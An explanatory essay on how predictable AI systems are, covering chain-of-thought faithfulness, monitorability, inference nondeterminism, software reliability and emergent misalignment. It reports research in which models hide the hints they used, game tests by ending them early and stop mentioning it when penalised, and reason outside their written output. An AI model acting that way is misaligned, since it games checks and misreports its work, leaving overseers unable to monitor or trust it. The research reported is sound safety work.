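In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints they use. The researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions and looked for cases in which a model changed its answer to match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of these cases, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). The article's Japanese version, 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), gives a figure of 39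 per cent for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Claude texts that left out the hint were about 1.4 times as long as those that mentioned it, and often went through the options one by one, so saving space does not explain the omissions.

Planted hints are artificial, so Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes both times, or no both times, with a plausible argument for each. The researchers found preliminary evidence that the cause was a bias towards yes or no, which the arguments did not mention. The rate of these contradictions reached 13 per cent for one model in general use, but was 0.37 per cent for R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with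 written reasoning.

The last figure and the same model's seemingly far worse result in Anthropic's test measure different things. Anthropic counted how often the text mentioned an influence the researchers knew was there. Conmy and colleagues counted contradictions, which appear only when a hidden influence is strong enough to spoil one of the answers, so a model could leave out most of what influenced it and still contradict itself very rarely.

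Even a partial record can be useful. In 2025 research by OpenAI, which Naru News also describes, a monitoring program checked whether a model was cheating by ending its software tests early so that they would seem to pass. The program caught 60 per cent of cases from the model's actions alone, and 95 per cent when it could also read the model's reasoning. But when the researchers trained another model with penalties for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it cheated less often but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating. How much an observer can learn from a model's reasoning may therefore depend on how its developers trained it.

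In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were poor at controlling what their reasoning contained, which makes it harder for them to keep something out of it. OpenAI found some reassurance in this limit. By December, the UK's AI Security Institute was more worried. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening.

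One of these is the need to write out intermediate steps. A forward pass of Llama 70B ends after 80 layers, so a calculation that takes thousands of successive steps has to continue through the tokens the model writes. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best figure for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the written sequence.

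To check whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation, researchers therefore have to examine the computation too. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translated what happens in successive layers into words and trained a program to use these descriptions to find where the written reasoning goes wrong.

### Whether any system is wholly inscrutable

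Ordinary software can be opaque in much the same way. Creel's example is the large climate model, which scientists assemble over many years from separate models of parts such as the oceans, clouds and ice. To make these models work together, programmers add kludges, local fixes that have no basis in the theory. After enough of these, the program may no longer follow the algorithm given in its descriptions, and nobody can say exactly what algorithm it does follow.

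This weakens the contrast between programs that people understand and networks that they don't, but the two still differ in how their parts can be explained. Unless AI wrote it, a kludge in a program was somebody's solution to a problem, and a patient colleague might discover what the problem was. For a single weight, the only explanation available is usually that its value, along with billions of others, reduced the errors in training.

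The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that people who call a system impossible to understand focus too much on its mechanism. Outsiders can also examine why the system was built, what data, methods and assumptions its builders used, and why they decided it was good enough to use. They can compare its inputs with its outputs and their effects. In Kroll's view, no system is wholly inscrutable, because the people who put it to use must have had reasons for thinking it adequate. If they had none, he would blame malpractice rather than the technology.

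He gives the example of a program that assesses borrowers and has learned that well-dressed people tend to repay their loans. Good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could easily exploit such a rule by dressing up. A lender who tests the program properly should find the problem and reject the program. The lender could do this without inspecting any weights, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the clothes and seeing whether the decisions differ.

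Kroll is right that ignorance of the mechanism doesn't excuse a company from knowing what its product does. But his argument is mainly about responsibility, and it supports some kinds of prediction much better than others. The lender may be able to use its documents and test results to estimate how often the program is wrong, provided that future applicants resemble those in the tests. An applicant can't use them to find out what the program will decide, and the lender can test whether clothes affect the decision only if it thinks to do so. Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally difficult to understand, and recommends careful experiments instead.

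Kroll was writing before companies sold general-purpose language models to the public, and his approach also works best for a system with one well-defined job. The purpose of a credit program can be stated in a sentence and implies what to test. Developers intend a language model to help with almost anything people might type, so their intentions give much less guidance about what it will do with a particular request.

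Turing noticed that a teacher who doesn't know what is happening inside a machine may still be able to predict it to some extent. Most users of language models are in this position. They can be confident that a model will name Paris when asked for the capital of France, although they have never seen its weights and would learn nothing useful from them. They rely on what the model was trained to do and how it has answered before, much as Dennett's chess player relied on the computer to find a good move.

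## Does the same input give the same output?

A user who asks a language model the same question twice often gets two different answers. Random sampling accounts for much of this, but the answers can also differ at temperature 0, when the program always takes the token with the highest score. Usually this is because the two runs had inputs that differed in a way the user couldn't see, which is consistent with the premise that a processor that receives the same inputs again will do the same thing again.

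### Why the order of addition matters

Neural networks mostly calculate with floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of leading digits and an exponent that sets the scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) illustrates the consequences with numbers that keep only three digits. Both 1230 and 23.4 fit this format, but their exact sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the computer rounds it to 1250.

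Adding another 23.4 gives 1273.4, which the machine stores as 1270. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 46.8, and 1230 + 46.8 = 1276.8, which it stores as 1280. The sum therefore depends on the order in which the machine adds the three numbers. Real formats are usually more precise, but a 16-bit format that many language models use keeps only between two and three decimal digits, although the machine normally works with more while it is adding.

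The lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders. Rounding produced 102 different totals, all less than 10^-16 from zero. But the same order always gives the same total. When the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last bit. Rounding alone therefore can't explain why a model's answers vary, because something must also change the order of the additions.

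### How a busy server changes an answer

On most servers, the order depends on how many people are using the model.

1. The server handles several users' requests together in a batch, because this is faster. The busier it is, the larger the batch.
2. The size of the batch determines how the program divides the additions among the processor's cores. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, give an example with two cores and four numbers to add for each request. With four requests, each core adds up whole requests from left to right. With one request, a core would stand idle, so the program gives each core half of the sum.
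3. Suppose the numbers are 1230, 23.4, 23.4 and 23.4, and the machine keeps three digits. Adding from left to right gives 1250, then 1270, then 1290. The two halves come to 1250 and 46.8, which add up to 1300.
4. Such differences pass through the layers and slightly change the scores of the tokens. The top token usually stays on top, but if two tokens are almost level, they can change places.
5. The two texts then continue from different tokens and may soon have little in common.

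Thinking Machines Lab tested this by asking Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, ending with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 runs can account for at most 8 of the 80 different answers, so the other 992 must have diverged later.

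Queens is part of New York City, so that split was harmless, but other splits can change the answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (*Detent*, 2026) gave a smaller Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems under three different loads, again at temperature 0. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33.

### What the server sees and what the user sees

A server like this is still deterministic. As Thinking Machines Lab points out, it would give exactly the same answers if it received the same requests together. Other people's requests are part of its input, but an individual user can't see them, just as someone watching the lamp on Turing's wheel can't see the hidden lever.

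Other people's requests can affect the output for reasons besides rounding. In models that send each token to a few experts, an expert may be able to take only a limited number of tokens. *DiFR* (2025) notes that which experts process one user's text can then depend on what else is in the batch.

Even a server's operator sometimes can't reproduce a result. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a model rerun on the same input on Nvidia's GH200 chip gave bit-identical results at only 30 per cent of positions in the text. One routine in an Nvidia library caused the differences. Disabling it made every position match and did not slow the model.

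### What repeatable answers cost

The fix is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, even when another order would be faster. Programmers call such code batch-invariant. With batch-invariant code, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Producing 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the default code and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. Improving the part of the code that compares each token with earlier ones reduced this to 42 seconds.

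Others soon built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* described a faster version for SGLang, a popular program for running language models. *LLM-42* (2026) examined what happens when only one user needs a repeatable answer. Suzuki (2026) needed repeatability for a system that prepares assessments of medical device documents, described in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. Their measurements are hard to compare directly because the models, chips and loads differed.

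| Source | Test | Cost of repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, September 2025 | Qwen3-8B in SGLang | 34 per cent slower on average |
| *LLM-42*, January 2026 | 11 requests, of which one had to be repeatable | 56 per cent fewer tokens a second for the whole batch |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | Three large models in vLLM, a rival of SGLang | Up to 74 per cent fewer tokens a second |
| Suzuki, October 2026 | Gemma 4 31B in vLLM, eight requests at a time | 18 per cent longer |
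| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Their own method, Detent, in the same programs | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token |

Detent adds little overhead because it keeps most of the fast routines. Many of these routines each add numbers in a fixed order, but results vary because the program switches between routines as the batch changes. Detent fixes the few values that determine which routine the program uses. The operator has to tune these values to the expected traffic, and in the worst case, settings for the wrong kind of traffic made the model about four times slower.

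Zhao and colleagues keep the size of the batch constant instead. Their program processes each prompt separately, then fills any empty places in the batch with dummy entries. This method produced 15 to 324 per cent more tokens a second than batch-invariant code, but it wastes computation when few people are using the server.

These methods don't always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang by comparing scores bit for bit. vLLM's mode passed every test on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Gemma 3 4B its scores matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. Qin and colleagues then wrote their own program and a computer-checked proof, nearly 65,000 lines long, that other requests cannot affect a user's scores. As with seL4, the proof assumes that the compiler and the hardware work correctly.

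The guarantee also holds only for one set-up. When Suzuki moved the assessment system from one model of Nvidia chip to another, 30 of 650 verdicts changed, although the prompts were identical. Two chips of the new model gave identical results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports code that gives identical results on three generations of chips, but only for one type of layer.

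Customers of commercial services can't make any of these changes themselves. Suzuki sent the same 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments of models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, five times on each of two days. In each request, Suzuki asked whether the documents for a blood glucose meter met a particular requirement. Every deployment gave differing responses to at least one request, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one verdict. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts throughout one day but had changed one or two by the next, so a customer who tested it for only one day would have thought its verdicts were stable.

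Suzuki couldn't tell what caused the variation in the commercial services, but could identify it on a private server. There, 58 of the 70 responses varied with batch-invariant code switched off, and none varied with it on.

### Random draws and recorded seeds

Temperature 0 is no longer available for many leading models. Eight of Suzuki's 14 deployments rejected the setting, and four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Without temperature 0, the program draws tokens at random, so repeating an answer requires the same draws as well as the same scores.

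LMSYS does this with a seed for each request. For every token in the vocabulary, a fixed formula turns the seed into a number u between 0 and 1. The program then picks the token with the largest value of

z_i / T − ln(−ln u_i)

where z_i is the token's score and T the temperature. This selects each token with exactly the probability that ordinary sampling would give it. Suppose three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The totals are about 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the program picks the second token, which had a 24 per cent chance. The same seed and scores will always lead to the same choice.

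The seed must belong to the request rather than to its place in the batch. Otherwise, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a request that moves up when another one finishes would receive different random numbers. A seed also doesn't prevent rounding differences, which can slightly change the scores and so change the choice when two totals are nearly equal. Suzuki notes that providers describe their seeds as "best effort".

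If nobody recorded the seed, an investigator with the weights can't repeat the random draws but can still calculate the probability of each token in a saved answer.

### Races between threads

Ordinary software had a similar problem long before language models. Suppose a counter is at 5 and two threads each add 1. If one finishes before the other starts, the result is 7. If both read the 5 before either writes, both write 6, and one addition is lost. Programmers call this dependence on timing a race. Races are one reason rr runs threads one at a time.

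Processors have an atomic add instruction that prevents lost additions. With whole numbers, this gives the same total every time, because 5 + 1 + 1 is 7 in any order. Floating-point additions aren't lost either, but the threads may add in a different order on each run, which can change the rounding.

Thinking Machines Lab showed that such races are mostly not the cause of the variation in language models' answers, although many people had blamed them, because a typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. Atomic adds do occur in the backward pass of training, which calculates how to adjust the weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a paper on the Chinese language model of that name, describes removing them by giving each core its own place to add and then combining the subtotals in a fixed order. It reports that making both training and use of the model repeatable slowed them very little.

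### Chips that calculate wrongly

All of this assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. Logic gates remove small disturbances in voltage, but they can't correct a defective gate. When a chip produces a wrong result without any error message, engineers call it silent data corruption. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a processor's miscalculation that led to missing rows in a database.

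Meta (2025) puts the rate of these faults at about one per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of bits flipping because of radiation and similar causes. Someone with a single chip can mostly ignore the risk. But Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, and at that rate about 16 of them would be defective.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) report that Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of LLM training to silent data corruption. Google estimated that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

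Defects can be hard to find because a chip may fail only at certain temperatures, with certain data, or after months of use. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective graphics processors from a large cluster and report that the industry's standard tests miss more than 60 per cent of faulty devices. The wrong numbers can also look plausible. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that, in simulations that took over three million hours of computing, most bit-flip corruptions changed more than one bit.

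Ma and colleagues studied 15 defective servers by having each one train a model alongside a healthy server. They fixed the order of every operation, so any difference between the two servers' results had to come from a fault. Repeatable software therefore also helps engineers detect bad hardware, because without it they can't tell a fault from ordinary differences in rounding. Three of the defective servers made no mistakes in the first experiment, while the worst got nearly 3 per cent of the numbers wrong in one type of calculation. The errors often came in bursts.

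### Small changes in training

A small difference can do more lasting damage during training than in a single answer, because it may end up in the weights. For example, suppose both weights of the perceptron that learned "and" start at 0.20 instead of 0. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 0.40, which is too low, so the learning algorithm adds 0.3 to each weight. The sum is now exactly 1, but it has to be more than 1, so the algorithm adds 0.3 to each weight again and stops with both at 0.80.

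If one of the weights starts at 0.21 instead, the sum after the first correction is 1.01, which is enough, and the algorithm stops with weights of 0.51 and 0.50. The initial difference of 0.01 has grown to about 0.3.

Both perceptrons get all four training examples right, so tests on those examples would not distinguish them. But if both inputs are 0.9, a case not in the training data, the sums are 1.44 and about 0.91, so one perceptron outputs 1 and the other outputs 0.

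Large networks normally start from random weights, so a different seed gives a different starting point. Ma and colleagues found that even when two models started from the same weights, errors from defective chips could make one model's weights drift away from those of the model trained on a healthy server, although both models did about equally well in training. When they trained existing models further, most defective servers again gave results similar to the healthy server's, but on some the errors occasionally ruined the model.

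Rounding can have a similar effect in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. One program usually generates the answers and another adjusts the weights, and they may round differently when calculating the same probabilities. In a test by Xin and colleagues on a small model, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 in about 200 steps. When both programs added numbers in the same order, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.843.

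Developers can now repeat some training runs exactly. LMSYS reports two separate reinforcement learning runs of Qwen3-8B with identical curves. An exact repeat requires the same data in the same order, the same seeds and suitable settings throughout the software. Developers can then recreate a network, but they still have to run the training to find out what weights a given starting point leads to.

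### Repeating an answer and foreseeing it

An operator who controls the weights, the software and the chips can remove nearly all of this variation from a model's answers. The best current method adds between 4 and 17 per cent to the time per token, and the operator also has to keep the set-up unchanged. Hardware faults will still occur, but repeating the calculation on another machine will reveal most of them. A customer who uses the model through a website has to rely on the provider to do all this.

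Exact repetition lets a developer test a prompt before release. It also helps identify what caused a change in output. Suzuki points out that if an assessment changes after someone edits a document or replaces a chip, the edit or the new chip must be responsible.

But a rehearsal is still a run of the model, and it doesn't show what the model will do if the user adds a word. A repeatable answer can also be a bad one. Qin and colleagues give the example of a program that returns a score of zero for every token, whatever the prompt, which makes it deterministic but useless.

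A model that gives different outputs for the same input can still be predictable in some respects. In the mathematics test by Xin and colleagues, the load on the server changed the answers to 33 problems, but the share of correct answers stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent.

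## What do past runs say about the next one?

In 1950 Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for an untried number. He was responding to the argument that people can't be machines because no laws govern all their behaviour. He replied that such laws may exist without anyone finding them, and that his program showed someone could observe even a simple machine for a thousand years without discovering its rule.

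Asking a question every two seconds for a thousand years would cover about 16 billion of the 10^16 possible numbers, or one in 630,000. But an observer who identified the program could predict the remaining replies without seeing them. If a unit of storage was one bit, there were at most 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible programs. Each sixteen-figure reply can cut the number of candidates by a factor of up to 10^16, so about 20 replies could rule out every program whose replies were unrelated to the real one's. The observer would then have enough information to predict the other replies but, without a shortcut, would have to search through some 10^301 candidates to use it. Someone with a copy of the program could predict any reply by working through its instructions. Modern encryption relies on prediction being much harder from the replies alone than with the program or its key.

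### A lamp with a secret code

The mathematician Edward Moore studied the general problem in a 1956 paper, *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. He imagined an observer who can press a machine's buttons and see its outputs but cannot open it. One of his examples works like a combination lock.

Suppose a box has ten numbered buttons and a lamp that lights only when the last six digits pressed match a secret code. The box needs just seven states to track how much of the code the latest digits match. A second box looks the same, but its lamp never lights.

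An observer has to try all one million possible codes to be sure which box is which. Entering them one after another takes six million presses, or 69 days at one press a second. Overlapping the codes is faster, since pressing 1234567 tries both 123456 and 234567. The shortest sequence takes 1,000,005 presses, or about eleven and a half days. After 1,000 presses, the observer has tried at most 995 codes, so a code chosen at random has a 99.9 per cent chance of still being hidden.

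According to the computer scientist Yannakakis, the observer must try d^(n−1) combinations for a lock with n states and d possible inputs. A lock with a twenty-digit code has only 21 states, but trying every code at a billion presses a second would take over 3,000 years.

An observer who knows that the box has at most seven states can find out whether it is plain or a lock by testing it for long enough. Without such a limit, no test can rule out a lock, because the code might be longer than any sequence tried. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) defines a black box as a system about which observers can never know more than a finite list of inputs and outputs. Any such list in which the lamp stays dark fits both the plain box and infinitely many locks.

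Reading the machine's table of states would reveal the code immediately, unless the programmer had stored it in scrambled form, as in the password program described earlier. But few programs are deliberately built like locks, and most people feel that a program that has worked a thousand times will probably work again. Statistics can show how far a record without failures justifies that belief.

### What a clean record is worth

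Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs people give it, and testers draw N inputs at random from the same source. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^N. With N = 1,000 and p = 0.3 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent, and it is lower for any higher p. So when 1,000 tests produce no failures, statisticians call 0.3 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For any large N, the bound is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

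The bound describes how often bad programs would pass such a test. It does not give a 95 per cent chance that this program's failure rate is below 0.3 per cent, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. To estimate that chance, an assessor must also start with a belief about the program's failure rate, called a prior. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the expected rate after N successes is 1/(N + 2), or about 0.1 per cent after 1,000. The 95 per cent bound is then almost the same as before.

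These figures are good enough for a web browser. For airliners, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even a system that only just met the requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But the American rule they cite excluded software faults, and the industry's guidelines asked for good engineering practice instead of setting a failure rate for software, because no available method could establish one.

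Littlewood and Strigini also worked out how long a program is likely to keep going after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no particular prior belief, the chance that it lasts for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, a 10% chance of another 9,000, and about a 0.1% chance of another million.

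Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. If the system just met this standard, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems.

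Computers have since become much cheaper, so engineers can now run very large numbers of tests in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcomed this but pointed out that the result now depends on whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

### Fixing faults and adding versions

Testers usually fix the faults they find, but the program improves more and more slowly. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

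A repair can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one. After each repair, the record of failure-free runs strictly applies only to the previous version of the program, so testers need another long period without failures to regain their confidence.

Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly.

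A test record with no shared failures can't establish that versions fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably not reveal a shared failure. Anyone who then assumed independence would underestimate the rate of shared failures by a factor of about 300.

### What evidence from outside the tests can add

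An assessor who starts with a favourable prior needs less testing, but Littlewood and Strigini show how favourable it has to be. In one of their examples, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and the assessor wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. To do so, the assessor must have put that chance at 46 per cent before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

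The prior therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as examining the code. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Let c be the probability that a program contains no serious faults at all, and q the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does contain some. The probability of n flights without a failure is then

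c + (1 − c) · (1 − q)^n

Suppose c is 90 per cent and q is one in 10,000. The first part stays at 90 per cent however many flights there are, but over a million flights the second part shrinks to almost zero, because a faulty program would almost certainly have failed by then. Without the first part, the chance of a million clean flights would be about 10^-44.

Reviews, analysis and proofs can support a high value of c, which no feasible number of flights could do alone. Flight tests still matter in case the program does have faults. Rushby and colleagues suggest there may be about 1,000 test flights before certification, whereas a successful type of aircraft may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime. They argue that regulators at first need only enough confidence to cover the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six,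 when the fleet is larger.

This plausibly explains why airliner software has been certified with some success. The explanation's weak point is the value of c. Rushby and colleagues suggested asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they expected ever to fail, or counting how many had failed. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting the most relevant data, such as how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

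### Failures that come in clusters

The formula 3/N also assumes that the tests are independent, so that a failure on one input doesn't make a failure on the next more likely. Salako and Zhao examine the case where failures come in clusters, as they might if a sensor's reading drifts slowly through values that the software handles badly.

Suppose a program fails on 1 per cent of inputs. If the failures are independent, its chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row is about 0.004 per cent, so a clean record would be strong evidence against such a high rate. Now suppose the program still fails on 1 per cent of inputs, but each failure has a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another. Failures then come in runs of about 100, separated by about 9,900 successes. A series of 1,000 tests can easily fit between two runs, and the chance of passing them all rises to about 90 per cent.

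The overall failure rate is the same in both cases, but the clean record provides almost no evidence in the second. Assuming independence is more reasonable for a system such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, which acts rarely and returns to the same state each time. Salako and Zhao recommend that assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation instead of assuming it.

### Ariane 5

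All these calculations also assume that the tests resemble later use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that engineers have no general way to calculate a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. The same operating system may be much more reliable at one site than at another.

Software with a good record can still fail when it is reused in a new system. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The cause was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software was almost the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

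1. A routine for aligning the system calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed. It converted this from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit whole number, as BTW Media describes. Such a whole number can't exceed 32,767.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4. The number became too large and the conversion failed.
3. The specification required the system's processor to shut down after any such error. Its writers had been thinking of random hardware faults, after which a backup unit could take over.
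4. The backup had the same software and the same kind of data, so it failed in the same way at almost the same moment.

The routine had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, it kept running for a while so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly after a late interruption, which they did once, in 1989. The project kept it on Ariane 5 for commonality with the earlier rockets, presumably because people thought it unwise to change software that had worked.

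Engineers had analysed which conversions could fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three alone because they thought physical limits or a large safety margin made an error impossible. Converting one of those three failed, which led to the rocket's destruction. The engineers had not checked the three variables against Ariane 5's planned trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the system's specification.

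The machine's behaviour was predictable in almost every sense. People could read the code, and investigators reproduced the failure in a simulation after the accident. The board concluded that a ground test using simulated signals from the planned flight would have exposed the problem before launch. Ariane 4's successes were good evidence about further flights of Ariane 4, but they gave no evidence of how the software would handle numbers larger than any Ariane 4 had produced. The project had assumed that software was correct unless a fault was found, and the board recommended instead treating it as faulty until the best available methods can show that it is correct.

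### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

Popular language models receive billions of requests a day, so one can complete 3 billion runs in days. But its developers want to know about dangerous answers before they release it, when they may have tested only a few hundred or thousand prompts. If none of 1,000 prompts produces a dangerous answer, the usual upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 0.3 per cent, so a billion answers could still include up to 3 million dangerous ones.

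*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each test. A model samples its answers randomly, so a prompt that produced a refusal may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous answer. Developers can estimate this chance by running the prompt many times or, for a particular answer, calculate it directly from the model's token probabilities. Even if none of the 1,000 prompts produced the answer, developers can still measure how likely each one was to produce it.

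Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and those probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing the dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The base-ten logarithms of these probabilities are −6 and −4, so using ten times as many prompts shrinks the logarithm to two thirds of its size. Jones and colleagues assume that every further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same factor. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a logarithm of about −2.67, or a 0.2 per cent chance, and the worst in 100,000 would have about a 1.7 per cent chance. In practice, they estimate the factor by fitting a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

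Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

| Measure | Their method | Simpler method based on the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
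| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34 per cent | 72 per cent |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. Others were much better, with 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts falling within a factor of ten when a sample of 900 prompts was used to forecast results for 90,000. Even a rough warning is far more useful for deciding whether to release a model than a list of 900 refusals.

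The method works because a probability can rise gradually, whereas an ordinary program's output is simply right or wrong. A rising probability of a bad answer can therefore give warning before one appears. But the method can only extrapolate to more prompts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to what they learn. In Moore's terms, the method can show that a lock is close to opening, but not if the lock's lamp stays completely dark until the last digit.

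### Predicting success on a particular task

Users often want to know whether a model will manage a particular task, which an average score can't show. Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to predict this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They drew up 18 scales for what a question demands, such as particular kinds of knowledge or reasoning, and had a language model rate questions from 63 tasks on each scale. They trained a simple program to predict from these ratings whether each of 15 language models would answer a given question correctly.

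It did better than programs that worked directly from the text of the question, especially on kinds of task absent from its training data. It uses a rough theory of what makes questions hard, which carries over to some new cases, so it does more than extrapolate from similar runs. Its predictions are still probabilities, and they cover only whether an answer is correct, which is one of several things people may want to know about it.

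### When a small change in training has large effects

Developers frequently retrain their models, and records of past runs then describe an older version, as they do after a program is repaired. It can be especially hard to predict how far the effects of a change to a trained network will spread.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. They expected the model to write insecure code. But when they asked it questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original model never did.

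When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the retrained model did not give such answers. Inspecting only the code in the two sets of examples would have given no reason to expect different results.

Experts did not foresee the original result either. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a survey before the result was published showed it was highly unexpected. Such a survey is stronger evidence of unpredictability than later accounts of surprise, since people may misremember what they expected. But it doesn't show that the effect is unpredictable in principle. Researchers have since produced the effect with other training data, such as bad medical advice, and a developer who knows about it can now test for it after retraining.

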